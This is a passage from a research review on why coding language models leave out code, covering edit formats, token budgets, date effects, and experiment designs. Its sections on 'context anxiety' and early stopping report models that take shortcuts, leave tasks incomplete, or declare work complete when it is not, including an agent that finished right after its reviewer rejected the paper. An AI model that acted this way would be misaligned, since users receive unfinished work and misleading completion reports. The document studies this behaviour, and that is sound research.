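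In the other ablation, Gauthier removed an instruction from Aider's system prompt that encourages "high level diffs", which give a new version of a whole function or block instead of changing scattered lines. Without it, editing errors increased by 30 to 50%. Unlike patching, an instruction can affect what the model writes, and asking for a new version of a whole function comes close to asking for complete code. Gauthier published the instruction's effect on editing errors but not on lazy comments, so some of the drop from 12 to 4 may have come from the instruction rather than the diff format.

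Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, tested a similar difference in layout. They trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on the same editing data in different formats. The model averaged 54.4% across five test scores when each edit listed all the old lines and then all the new ones, and 45.1% when old, new and unchanged lines were mixed, as in an ordinary unified diff. Mixing the lines also lowered the average in the three other versions of this comparison, by 4 to 10 points.

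The same model averaged 55.9% after training on search/replace edits. A high-level diff contains almost the same text as a SEARCH/REPLACE block, and after equal training on both layouts, neither had much of an advantage. The large advantage of unified diffs in 2023 therefore more likely came from GPT-4 Turbo's greater familiarity with them, or from Aider's prompt and patching, than from the layout. This inference is tentative because Cheng and colleagues used much smaller models and did not measure elision.

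### Later comparisons of edit formats

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing edit formats while keeping everything else fixed. It contains 1,000 edits from the histories of open-source projects, 200 each in Python, JavaScript, Java, Kotlin and Rust. In one task, the model is given the old and new code and has to write the diff between them. A program then applies the diff to the old code and checks whether the result exactly matches the new code. The model doesn't have to decide what to change, so the task mainly tests whether it can write the format.

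The benchmark also gives the added lines a separate F1 score, where 1 is perfect, even if the edit cannot be applied. This score combines the share of required lines that the model wrote with the share of its added lines that were required.

| Model | Exact match, unified diff | Exact match, search/replace | Added lines, unified diff | Added lines, search/replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
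| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Search/replace beat unified diffs in every row except the last, the opposite of what Gauthier found in 2023. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search/replace is easier for capable models because each replacement is independent of the others, whereas a unified diff has to be consistent throughout. They also applied diffs strictly, without Aider's methods for repairing faulty hunks, which had helped unified diffs in Gauthier's experiment.

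The scores for added lines help separate missing code from edits that fail to apply. GPT-4o wrote the required lines about equally well in both formats, but its exact-match rate was 32 points higher with search/replace. However, the task gives the model little reason to shorten anything, because the finished code is already in the prompt and about 80% of the edits change 24 lines or fewer. Glukhov and colleagues did not count lazy comments.

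Two of their variants are relevant to familiarity. One replaced the plus and minus signs with the unfamiliar markers ADD and DEL. GPT-4.1's exact-match rate for writing diffs fell from 0.81 to 0.08, although it could apply diffs with these markers as well as ordinary ones. The other variant left out the line numbers, as Aider does. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 0.81 to 0.69, while Claude 4 Sonnet's barely changed. Glukhov and colleagues think the line numbers may help some models keep their hunks in order, even when the patching program ignores the numbers.

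Cheng and colleagues found that their model scored much lower when the patching program relied on line numbers. It averaged 33.2% with standard unified diffs located by line number, and 54.4% when the program located the change by the surrounding code.

How the prompt describes a format can matter as much as the format itself. When Glukhov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a unified diff, it scored 0.34 without a description of the format and 0.76 with one. Without the description, more than half of its answers were in another format, V4A, on which OpenAI had trained it extensively, according to the company's *Using GPT-4.1*. A short or vague description could therefore lower a format's score for reasons unrelated to its layout.

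Several experiments from 2026 also changed the edit format and kept the models fixed. Wang and colleagues found small differences between formats. DeepSeek-V3 passed 55.6% of exercises with search/replace and 52.4% with unified diffs, while DeepSeek-R1 passed 65.8% and 64.0%.

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the security researcher Can Bölük found much larger differences. He put small bugs into files from React, a widely used JavaScript library, and had 16 models repair them with three editing tools. Each model attempted 180 tasks three times. One tool used OpenAI's patch format, and another used text replacement. The third, which he calls hashline, labels every line with a short code so that the model can refer to a line without copying it. The patch format did worst for nearly every model. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% to 68.3% when the format changed,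 and Bölük attributes the low score to edits that failed mechanically.

He also reports that Grok 4 Fast's output fell by 61% because it no longer had to retry failed edits, which is another reason not to measure effort by output length.

*Hashline vs Replace*, a smaller test by nwyin, found no clear winner between text replacement and hashline. Three models passed 143 of 180 tasks with replacement and 136 with hashline. The test also suggests that forgiving patching may matter less now than it did in 2023. None of the 134 edits needed a feature that ignores small differences in spacing. In most of the 20 failed edits, the model had either included line numbers in the text to find or invented that text. But the feature was narrower than Aider's patching, which also handles missing comments and plus signs.

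*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) is the closest of these studies to the question of missing code. It tested how well models corrected large files of R code. Two of the models, gemma3 and llama3.1, almost never produced a valid edit block. In an additional experiment, the models returned only the complete definitions of the functions they had changed, and a program inserted these into the file. With review comments attached to the relevant code, both models were then correct in nearly every run. Since they could write complete functions, their earlier failures were not evidence that they were unwilling or unable to make the corrections.

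Developers of coding agents now often choose the edit format to suit the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that several independently developed agents had settled on exact string replacement, while Aider maintained 13 formats for different models. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that OpenCode gives GPT models a patch format and other models a search/replace tool. A comparison of two models in the same agent may therefore also be a comparison of two edit formats, and changing the format alone can reverse a ranking.

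### Repeating the test on a current model

None of these later experiments counts lazy comments, so the direct evidence that edit format affects elision is still the fall from 12 tasks to 4. A new test would need more tasks. If the true rates were 13.5% and 4.5%, as in Gauthier's results, an experiment with independent samples would need about 160 tasks per format for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. A paired design could need fewer if the same tasks tended to produce lazy comments in both formats. Current models may leave out code less often, which would increase the number of tasks needed.

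The procedure would be as follows:

1. Choose tasks that require long stretches of code whose correct length is known, such as moving large methods.
2. Describe both formats in similar detail, with one example each, and include the same instruction about writing whole functions.
3. Run every task several times in each format and save every raw answer.
4. Count lazy comments and syntax-tree nodes in the first answer, before any retry and whether or not the edit applies.
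5. Apply each saved answer twice, once with strict patching and once with forgiving patching.

The last step separates the effect of patching from the effect of format without calling the model again. If forgiving patching raises the score by the same amount in both formats, it can't explain a difference between them.

Two more conditions would help distinguish Gauthier's explanation from familiarity. The first keeps the format fixed and varies one sentence in the prompt, telling the model either that a program will apply the edit or that a colleague will read it. If the intended reader matters, the model should write fewer lazy comments when the prompt mentions a program. The second keeps that sentence fixed and replaces the plus and minus signs with unfamiliar markers. If familiarity matters, lazy comments should become more common, even among answers that follow the new format correctly.

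## Separating a real limit on output from being told about one

Besides the edit format, an investigator can vary how much text the model can produce. A limit can lead to missing code if the software running the model enforces it by cutting off an answer or refusing another attempt. If the prompt mentions a limit, the model may also write less, even if nothing enforces it. The word limits that Anthropic put in Claude Code's system prompt, for example, were only instructions.

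An experimenter can separate the effects of a real output limit from those of a stated one by testing every combination of the two, for example on a task whose complete answer needs 3,000 tokens.

| Real limit | Limit stated in the prompt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The usual number of lazy comments |
| 1,000 tokens | None | The answer breaks off, with no extra lazy comments before that point |
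| None | 1,000 tokens | Extra lazy comments, if the model responds to the statement |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Either a broken-off answer or a shortened one that fits |

The prediction in the second row follows because the software applies the limit from outside the model. The model writes its first 1,000 tokens from the same input and with the same probabilities as in the first row, so an unannounced limit can truncate an answer but can't lead the model to plan a shorter one. A model trained mostly on short answers may tend to write them, but it would do so in all four conditions.

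Comparing the third row with the first doesn't isolate the effect of the stated limit, because one prompt both mentions a limit and is a sentence longer. To separate these differences, a placebo sentence that doesn't mention limits can be added both with and without the real limit, making six conditions in total. The effect of mentioning a limit is then the difference between results with the limit sentence and results with the placebo.

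### A placebo-controlled test of token budgets

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran five of these six conditions. Their whole study had 5,835 runs, in which two open Qwen models repaired faulty Python programs.

In each run, the model received a faulty program and returned a complete corrected version. The harness ran hidden tests on it and reported only how many had passed. The model could then try again, for up to ten turns. Each turn used up budget equal to the length of the conversation so far plus whatever the model wrote, so a second attempt used more of it than the first. Under a cap, the harness ended the run when the remaining budget could not cover another turn with 512 tokens set aside for the answer.

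The main test used the 30-billion-parameter model qwen3-coder and 136 tasks from HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of short functions with bugs. The cap was 1,532 tokens, twice the number one attempt was estimated to use. Each condition had 544 runs, four per task. The budget sentence began "This task has a total budget of", gave the number of tokens, and explained that all input and output counted. The placebo sentence described the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations run on this system".

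| Cap enforced | Added sentence | Bugs fixed | Runs that ended at the cap | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 0 | 10,088 |
| No | Budget | 76.5% | 0 | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 253 | 630 |
| Yes | Placebo | 60.7% | 214 | 602 |
| Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 229 | 609 |

The cap lowered the share of bugs fixed by 20.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens spent per fixed bug from 13,720 to 1,179. Telling the model about the cap did not help. With the budget sentence, the share of bugs fixed was 2.8 points lower than with the placebo (interval −6.2 to +0.7), which is compatible with no effect or a modest loss, but hardly with a useful gain. Nabi and colleagues had set 10 points in advance as the smallest difference of interest.

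Other ways of telling the model about the limit made little difference. The share fixed was 56.5% when the prompt added "Plan your work and stay within this budget" and 54.3% when it included a warning that the attempt would end at the limit. The share was 58.0% with a running count of the remaining tokens and 58.7% with an irrelevant line in the same place. Each variant had only 138 runs, too few to reliably detect an effect of several points.

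Under a stricter cap of 1,000 tokens, with 408 runs per condition, the budget sentence did 4.2 points worse than the placebo, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2. Nabi and colleagues ran this test because a separate set of 18 tasks had suggested that announcing a tight cap helped by 7.4 points. That benefit did not appear in the larger sample, which is a good reason to distrust prompt experiments on a handful of tasks.

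### The effect of an irrelevant sentence

Under the cap, the placebo sentence raised the share of bugs fixed by 7.2 points over no sentence (interval 4.0 to 10.5), although it gave the model no information about the program or the budget. The budget sentence raised it by 4.4 points (0.7 to 8.1). Without the placebo condition, Nabi and colleagues would have found that announcing a budget helps, with a p-value of 0.014. With it, they could split the apparent benefit into two parts:

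budget sentence over no sentence (+4.4) = any sentence over no sentence (+7.2) + budget content over placebo (−2.8)

The same problem affects any experiment that compares prompts with and without an added sentence about a date, a reward or a deadline. A gain of a few points is not evidence that the model responded to the sentence's meaning.

However, the placebo was not perfectly neutral because it mentioned an evaluation, and a model may have learned to write more carefully when somebody is assessing its work. Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo wording and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. If a truly neutral sentence had no effect, then announcing the budget would have added 4.4 points after all. They propose repeating the test with several placebo sentences that differ in length, tone and topic. If all of them raised the score about equally, the mention of an evaluation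 could not explain the increase.

The missing sixth condition is the placebo sentence without a cap. In uncapped runs, the budget sentence raised the share fixed by 2.9 points, but without the placebo for comparison, the budget content may have contributed nothing to this gain. Uncapped runs with the budget sentence also used 8% fewer tokens. This does not show that the model was trying to use fewer tokens, because 15 fewer of these runs failed by continuing to a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which could account for the whole reduction.

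Nabi and colleagues measured how many bugs the model fixed, not how much code it left out, so their score, like Aider's, mixes missing code with other failures. The cap also mainly prevented further attempts rather than cutting one short. In each of the three capped conditions, the successful runs and those that ended at the cap account for all 544 runs, so every failed run used up its budget. Capped runs averaged about 600 tokens, which suggests that most had a single attempt. The result under the stricter cap is consistent with this, since the model fixed 57.4% of bugs with no added sentence, slightly more than under the looser cap.

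Much of the 20-point loss therefore probably comes from having less opportunity to try again. The loss doesn't show that a model with less room writes shorter code. The study's archive includes a transcript of every run, so another researcher could count the stubs. A more direct test would use long methods like those in Aider's refactoring benchmark, limit the length of a single answer, and count lazy comments in the text before any cut-off.

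### Context anxiety in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a model that left work unfinished, apparently because it misjudged how close it was to its limit. Cognition had just rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's new model. As Sonnet 4.5 approached the end of its context window, it began to summarize its progress and became quicker to close out tasks. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

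Reminders at the start of the prompt did not stop the model from wrapping up early, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Cognition also enabled a test version of a 1-million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, although it could use only a fifth of the window it appeared to have.

This is close to the comparison a crossed design needs, because the apparent limit grew without adding usable room. The model could also learn its apparent limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 4.5 tracks its token use and receives an update after every tool call. Anthropic says this helps prevent the model from abandoning tasks early. Enabling the larger window probably changed the total in those updates.

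But Cognition published no count of unfinished tasks before or after the change, and had no comparison group. It was also rewriting prompts at the time, and the long-context version of the model may have differed in other ways. An uncontrolled report like this can establish that a behavior occurs in real use and suggest a change worth testing, but it can't show how often the behavior occurs or how much of the improvement came from the larger apparent window. To measure these, Cognition would have had to run the same tasks with both windows under the same 200,000-token cap and count the unfinished ones.

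Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely when it detected its context limit approaching, and that Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this in the same harness. Since the harness was the same, the difference must come from the model.

In a post on harness design, Anthropic says that compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. Its engineers had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. Compaction frees space in the context, so a lack of space was probably not the whole problem.

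### How both results could be right

Nabi and colleagues found no benefit from telling a model its budget, while Cognition found that a model's apparent budget changed how it worked. These findings are compatible because the setups differed. Anthropic had built Sonnet 4.5 to track its token use, whereas the Qwen models received only a sentence or a short count in the prompt. The Qwen tasks were single functions, but Devin's could fill a long session. Devin could also stop early, which the model in the repair experiment had little opportunity to do because the harness kept requesting another attempt until the tests passed or the budget ran out.

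This last difference may matter more than the size of the model. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that searched for an answer and chose when to give it. Stating the budget with a counter did change when they stopped. When the source kept failing, 51–79% of their answers came on the last permitted action. Doubling the budget from eight actions to sixteen moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving success. These models treated the stated budget as a schedule and typically used all of it, the opposite of what Sonnet 4.5 did. Actions are also easier to count than tokens, and Nabi and colleagues suggest that telling an agent its budget may be more useful when the agent can count it.

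*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) provides more evidence that models differ. Its agents could compact their own context but were instructed to consider doing so only at 85% of the budget. Without that instruction, Kimi's median first compaction moved from about 84% of the budget to 29%, and Opus compacted at a median of 16%. GPT was less sensitive to the change. Early compaction isn't necessarily a mistake. In one comparison it let Kimi process 41% fewer input tokens in total, and many models are trained to keep their context short.

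A separate question is whether such models really fail because they doubt they have enough room to finish. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits. Other language models then searched the reasoning for statements that the task was too long to complete. Such statements appeared in 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Cognition had noticed the behavior. Stating that a puzzle is too long and cutting a coding session short may therefore be different behaviors.

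Answers that contained these statements were 15.3 percentage points less accurate, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. This correlation may not be causal, since complaints about length may appear when a model is already having trouble with the puzzle. To test whether training could change the behavior, Igbinedion and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on successful reasoning without such complaints. On seven-disk puzzles, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle in 30 to two.

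Models also misjudge how much budget a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five frontier models working without a budget constraint. They then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model either to give a range for the budget it still needed or to judge the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the ranges were more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

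Such optimism would lead an agent to run out of budget, not to stop early. It can coexist with context anxiety because Sonnet 4.5 underestimated the tokens it had left, whereas the models in BAGEN underestimated the tokens they would need. Lin and colleagues also found that task success correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates (about 0.35). Training raised one small model's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%, but after further training its estimated ranges still contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

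### Stopping with most of the budget left

A limit that an agent never reaches can't have cut its work short. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research projects, each with six days and $3,000 of credit for using the model. The agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. The two agents spent just over a third and about 40% of their credit. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

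Kirgis and colleagues think the agents don't recognize how much they can do in a few hours, because they learned from data about people, who work more slowly. A rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem and spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. But the harness for that run restarted the agent whenever it stopped early, so the two runs don't fairly compare the models' willingness to continue. Kirgis and colleagues also point to a public leaderboard where GPT-5.5's result has a note that someone had to prompt the agent to continue each time it stopped before time ran out.

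An agent can also stop early because it misread its input. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave agents millions of items to label and a budget of 5 million tokens. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file with a tool that showed only the first 49 lines. It overlooked a warning that the output was incomplete, labeled 49 items, and marked the task complete with about 4.95 million tokens left. The log shows a reading error, which an observer who saw only the unfinished labels and the unused budget might mistake for laziness.

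Of the 60 runs, the model stopped on its own in 39 and hit the token cap in 21. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated those 21, still stating the budget but no longer enforcing it. Some results improved greatly. For example, Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 1 is perfect. Some of the gains could be due to chance, because the researchers reran only the runs that had hit the cap, and unusually poor runs tend to be followed by better ones. Enforcement also explains only some of the weak results. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below the same model's score when it labeled items one at a time, and replacing the 21 runs reduced this to 47.

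Models vary widely in how much of their budget they leave unused. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, Gemini had used a median of 19% of its interaction budget when it wrongly declared a task done, while DeepSeek had used 96%. All the models had a fixed budget, so having a limit can't by itself explain why Gemini stopped so much sooner.

*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) removed the stated limit as well. Its coding agents wrote programs to play games, with no budget or deadline in the prompt. When an agent had not yet seen evidence that its program solved the game, the best predictor of when it would stop was the model used. The typical stopping point ranged from about 102,000 tokens of new input for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the median stopping points in different games were within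 15% of each other, although individual sessions varied two- to threefold.

If a model consistently stops at the same point when the prompt sets no limit, that suggests a habit from training. The harness may also contribute, since each company's models ran in that company's own software. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, had no consistent stopping point. It stopped only after its own tests passed, and whenever a final round of tests failed, it edited the program and tested again.

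## Changing the date the model is given

Unlike an output limit, the date can't directly reduce how much code a model returns, since a function that sorts a list looks the same in May and in December. A model that writes less code when only the date changes may therefore be imitating people who work less at certain times of year.

### The winter-break hypothesis

Many people slow down in late December and put off large projects until January, and much of what they write at work has a date on it. A model trained on such text could learn that people give shorter and less complete answers in December. ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date, so once that date reached December, the model may have answered as people tend to at that time of year. Science Times (2023) credits a version of this hypothesis to the ChatGPT user Mike Swoopskee.

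This is the imitation version of the motivational explanation. The idea appealed to users partly because OpenAI had said it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. The date the model is given changes every day even without an update, so it could explain how an unchanged model might get worse.

Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the chief technology officer of Databricks, suggested a slightly different mechanism to the trade publication CIO Dive. He said training text from December might be less detailed than text from May. A model could then learn to match the usual level of detail for a date without imitating anyone's reasons for working less. This mechanical explanation also predicts shorter code in December.

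The timing of the complaints fits the hypothesis only loosely. Science Times describes a case from the day after Thanksgiving in which ChatGPT told a user to fill in the remaining data, so the slowdown would have to begin in November. The hypothesis also predicts a recovery in January, and perhaps smaller dips on weekends and during the summer holidays. It can't explain why code is missing from responses when the model isn't given a date.

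### Lynch's test and the attempts to repeat it

On 11 December 2023, the developer Rob Lynch published a test of the hypothesis on X, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. According to the post, Lynch used OpenAI's API to ask GPT-4 Turbo to implement a machine learning task without using libraries. He told the model in one system prompt that it was May and in another that it was December, and collected 477 completions with each. The May completions averaged 4,298 characters and the December completions 4,086. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

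The spread of the lengths follows from these figures. The test statistic *t* is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error:

*t* = (4,298 − 4,086) / (*s* × √(2/477))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the individual lengths. The p-value corresponds to a *t* of about 5.2, so *s* is about 630 characters. The difference of 212 characters (95% confidence interval roughly 132 to 292) is therefore about a third of a standard deviation. If the lengths were normally distributed, a randomly chosen May completion would be longer than a randomly chosen December completion about 59% of the time. The tiny p-value reflects the large number of completions more than the size of the effect.

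Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, replied the next day that he still could not reproduce the result "at N=240". He had also applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data plausibly come from a normal distribution. The lengths failed the test, so he concluded that a t-test was unsuitable for comparing the averages. Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and found no difference, but does not name the test.

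Arawjo's objection barely weakens Lynch's result. A t-test needs the averages to be close to normally distributed, and the average of 477 values usually is, even when the values are not. If the lengths had a skewness of 2, like an exponential distribution, their average would have a skewness of 2/√477, or about 0.09. Most of that would cancel when one average was subtracted from the other. The Shapiro–Wilk test becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, so with hundreds of values it often detects departures from normality that barely affect a t-test. The model's output limit also prevents enormous outputs, a few of which could distort an average.

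The failure to reproduce the result is a more serious challenge. How serious depends on the replication's statistical power, which is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of completions needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. Lynch's result gives a *d* of about 0.34, so a replication needs about 140 completions per month. If the true difference is at the lower end of his confidence interval, it needs about 360.

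| Completions per month | Power if the true difference is 212 characters | Power if it is 132 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56% | 26% |
| 120 | 74% | 37% |
| 240 | 96% | 63% |
| 477 | Over 99% | 90% |

The top row matches a replication attempt described in *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, an undated summary of the debate by the Ximalaya Technology Team. An unnamed user collected 80 completions for each month and got a p-value of about 0.089. This may have been Arawjo's first attempt, since he wrote that he "still" could not reproduce the result. The summary does not say which month's completions were longer. If May's were, the gap was about 0.27 standard deviations, close to Lynch's estimate. The attempt would then support Lynch, even though its p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

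Arawjo's figure of 240 could be the number per month or the total. If it was the total, he had about a 25% chance of missing an effect as large as Lynch's. If it was the number per month, the chance was about 4%, which would make his result good evidence against an effect of that size.

Even then, the two results need not conflict. With 240 completions per month and the same spread, a difference of 110 characters would narrowly miss significance. It would also be only about 1.4 standard errors from Lynch's difference of 212, a gap that often arises by chance. Readers would need Arawjo's two averages, not just his non-significant result, to tell whether the experiments disagree.

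Zaharia told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could well be due to chance. Lynch's p-value makes random variation between completions an unlikely explanation for his own result, but something other than the time of year may have caused the difference between his two sets.

### Other possible causes of the difference

Lynch used only one task. His 477 completions per month give a precise estimate for that task, but they can't show whether December shortens code in general. GPT-4 Turbo might write longer code in December on another task, and more completions of the first task wouldn't reveal this. For a claim about GPT-4 Turbo's coding, the number of tasks matters at least as much as the number of completions.

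He also compared only two months and did not test placebo dates, which are dates that the hypothesis gives no reason to expect to differ, such as April and May or two Tuesdays in March. If changing the date from April to May also moved the average by 200 characters, the gap between May and December would not be evidence of a winter effect. A placebo sentence addresses the same problem in experiments on output limits.

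The order of the requests could matter too. *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o answered the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score varied with the time of day and the day of the week. If Lynch collected all the May completions before the December ones, a change in the service between the two batches could look like an effect of the date given to the model.

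Such changes can affect length. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions every day. On six days in September, the model gave August as its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data end) instead of the usual January. Its comments averaged 82.5 characters on those days, 16% longer than the average of 71.0 on days when it answered January. Anthropic may have been serving a different version of the model on those days, though the model's answers about its cutoff are weak evidence of this.

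Finally, Lynch measured the length of responses, not whether they left out code. TechRadar's *AI might take a 'winter break'* reported his result as a productivity drop of about 5%, but the 212-character difference is only about five lines of code, and the missing text may not have been code. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports Arawjo's view that the difference was too small for users to notice.

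However, a small drop in the average can hide failures that users would notice. If one in ten December completions left out half the program and the other nine were unchanged, the average length would also fall by 5%. A histogram of the lengths would help distinguish this from a slight shortening of every answer, and a count of lazy comments would show it more directly.

The problem did not disappear in spring either. The snapshot OpenAI released in April 2024 scored worse on Aider's refactoring benchmark than its predecessors, but it was a different model, so its score is not a test of the date's effect.

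### Later experiments with dates

No later study appears to have repeated Lynch's code-length comparison on a newer model, but two studies from 2026 changed only the date in the system prompt. Both were about whether hidden dates make test scores unreliable, but they provide some of the placebo comparisons that Lynch's test lacked.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and coding, using a baseline date and eight dates chosen at random from 2024 to 2026. Between two of these dates, the length of a model's answer to the same question differed on average by 5% for Mistral-24B, 27% for SmolLM3-3B, and 11% to 17% for the other four models. Changing the date arbitrarily can therefore change the length of individual answers by as much as the gap between Lynch's averages, or more.

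These percentages are not directly comparable with Lynch's 5%. Zahran and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable token, so each date produced one answer per question. They also averaged the size of the differences, ignoring direction. A date that lengthened half the answers and shortened the other half would score high without changing the average length.

Correct answers followed a similar pattern. Changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but total accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points because the changes largely canceled out. A one-day change switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions the computer processed together.

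One result from the same study could suggest a seasonal effect. Zahran and colleagues ranked all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 by how much each changed the model's next-token probabilities, compared with a baseline date in the summer of 2026. December dates changed the output of Llama-3.2-3B about twice as much as the median date did, and January dates five times as much. The month also explained much of the variation for Llama-3.1-8B. The year mattered more for Mistral-24B and gpt-oss-20B, and no part of the date mattered for SmolLM3-3B.

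Human holidays explain this poorly. The prompt template for both Llama models states a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date, and the models may react to the two dates being close together. January is also the month furthest from the July baseline used for these models. Zahran and colleagues say they would need a second baseline to distinguish between these explanations.

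Changing the date can also change the output a lot without making the model do less work. Of the six dates that most affected Llama-3.2-3B's output, 18 December 2024 gave the worst score on the coding problems. Even with that date, the model solved one more of the 96 problems than it did with the July baseline.

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with every date in 2024 and looked for patterns in their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Across 27 combinations of model and question set, the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. This correlation measures a steady rise or fall over the year, so it could miss a brief dip in December.

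A second check is better suited to the winter-break hypothesis. If models had learned the same human calendar, their scores should rise and fall on the same dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that both were above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, where chance would give 50%. A large dip shared by all the models would probably have raised this figure, but a small one lasting a few weeks might not have.

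They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days, from 3 to 9 December 2025. Its accuracy on one set of science questions varied by up to 4 percentage points, even though repeating the test with the same date gave identical scores. The season can't explain differences within a single week. Changing the wording of the system prompt affected one Llama model's accuracy about as much as changing the date did. The simplest explanation is that models are sensitive to small changes in their prompts, including changes to the date.

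For coding, the gap between a model's best and worst dates ranged from 1.8 to 7.3 percentage points, but the extremes of a year are bound to differ more than two typical dates. The problems were short functions, which leave little room for omitting code, and neither study counted missing code. Together, the studies are moderate evidence against a seasonal effect on accuracy across models, but only weak evidence about whether a December date leads to more lazy comments.

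### Designing a decisive test

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, so a new test would have to use a later model. The experimenter could take 60 coding tasks whose complete answers have a known length, such as moving long methods, and run each with five dates from every month, for a total of 60 dates and 3,600 completions. The five dates within a month serve as placebos for one another, since under the hypothesis there is little reason to expect different results for the 10th and the 12th of March. The dates should come from several years, with the same proportion of weekends in every month.

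A few extra conditions would help identify the cause of any difference:

| System prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No date | Measures the usual amount of missing code |
| A May date, plus a note that the software's license dates from December | Tests the word "December" when it is not the current month |
| A December date, plus a note that this is the team's busiest month | Tests whether a reason to work cancels the effect |
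| A May date, plus permission to abbreviate code the user already has | Acts as a positive control, a condition known to have an effect, to show that the test can detect elision |

The busy-month condition helps distinguish Zaharia's suggestion, that December text is less detailed, from the explanation that the model imitates people who slow down. If Zaharia is right, a note about the team's workload should make little difference, but a model that imitates people should write more complete code when the people in the prompt have a reason to work hard. Using the same note with a May date would show whether the note has this effect at any time of year.

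Some companies add the real date to a request without telling the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could give the date even with an empty system prompt, as could the open model Qwen3 when they used it through the service OpenRouter. An experimenter who sets the date to May in the prompt could therefore be contradicting a hidden line with a date in December. Running an open model on one's own computer avoids this, unless its prompt template also inserts a date. Experimenters should send the requests in random order so that changes in the service affect every month equally.

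The main outcomes should be the number of completions with lazy comments or stubs and the number of syntax-tree nodes missing from the moved method. Length can be a secondary measure. If 10% of completions normally contain a lazy comment, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 16% in December would require about 3,600 independent completions, 300 of them with December dates. Detecting a rise to 12% would require about 27,000.

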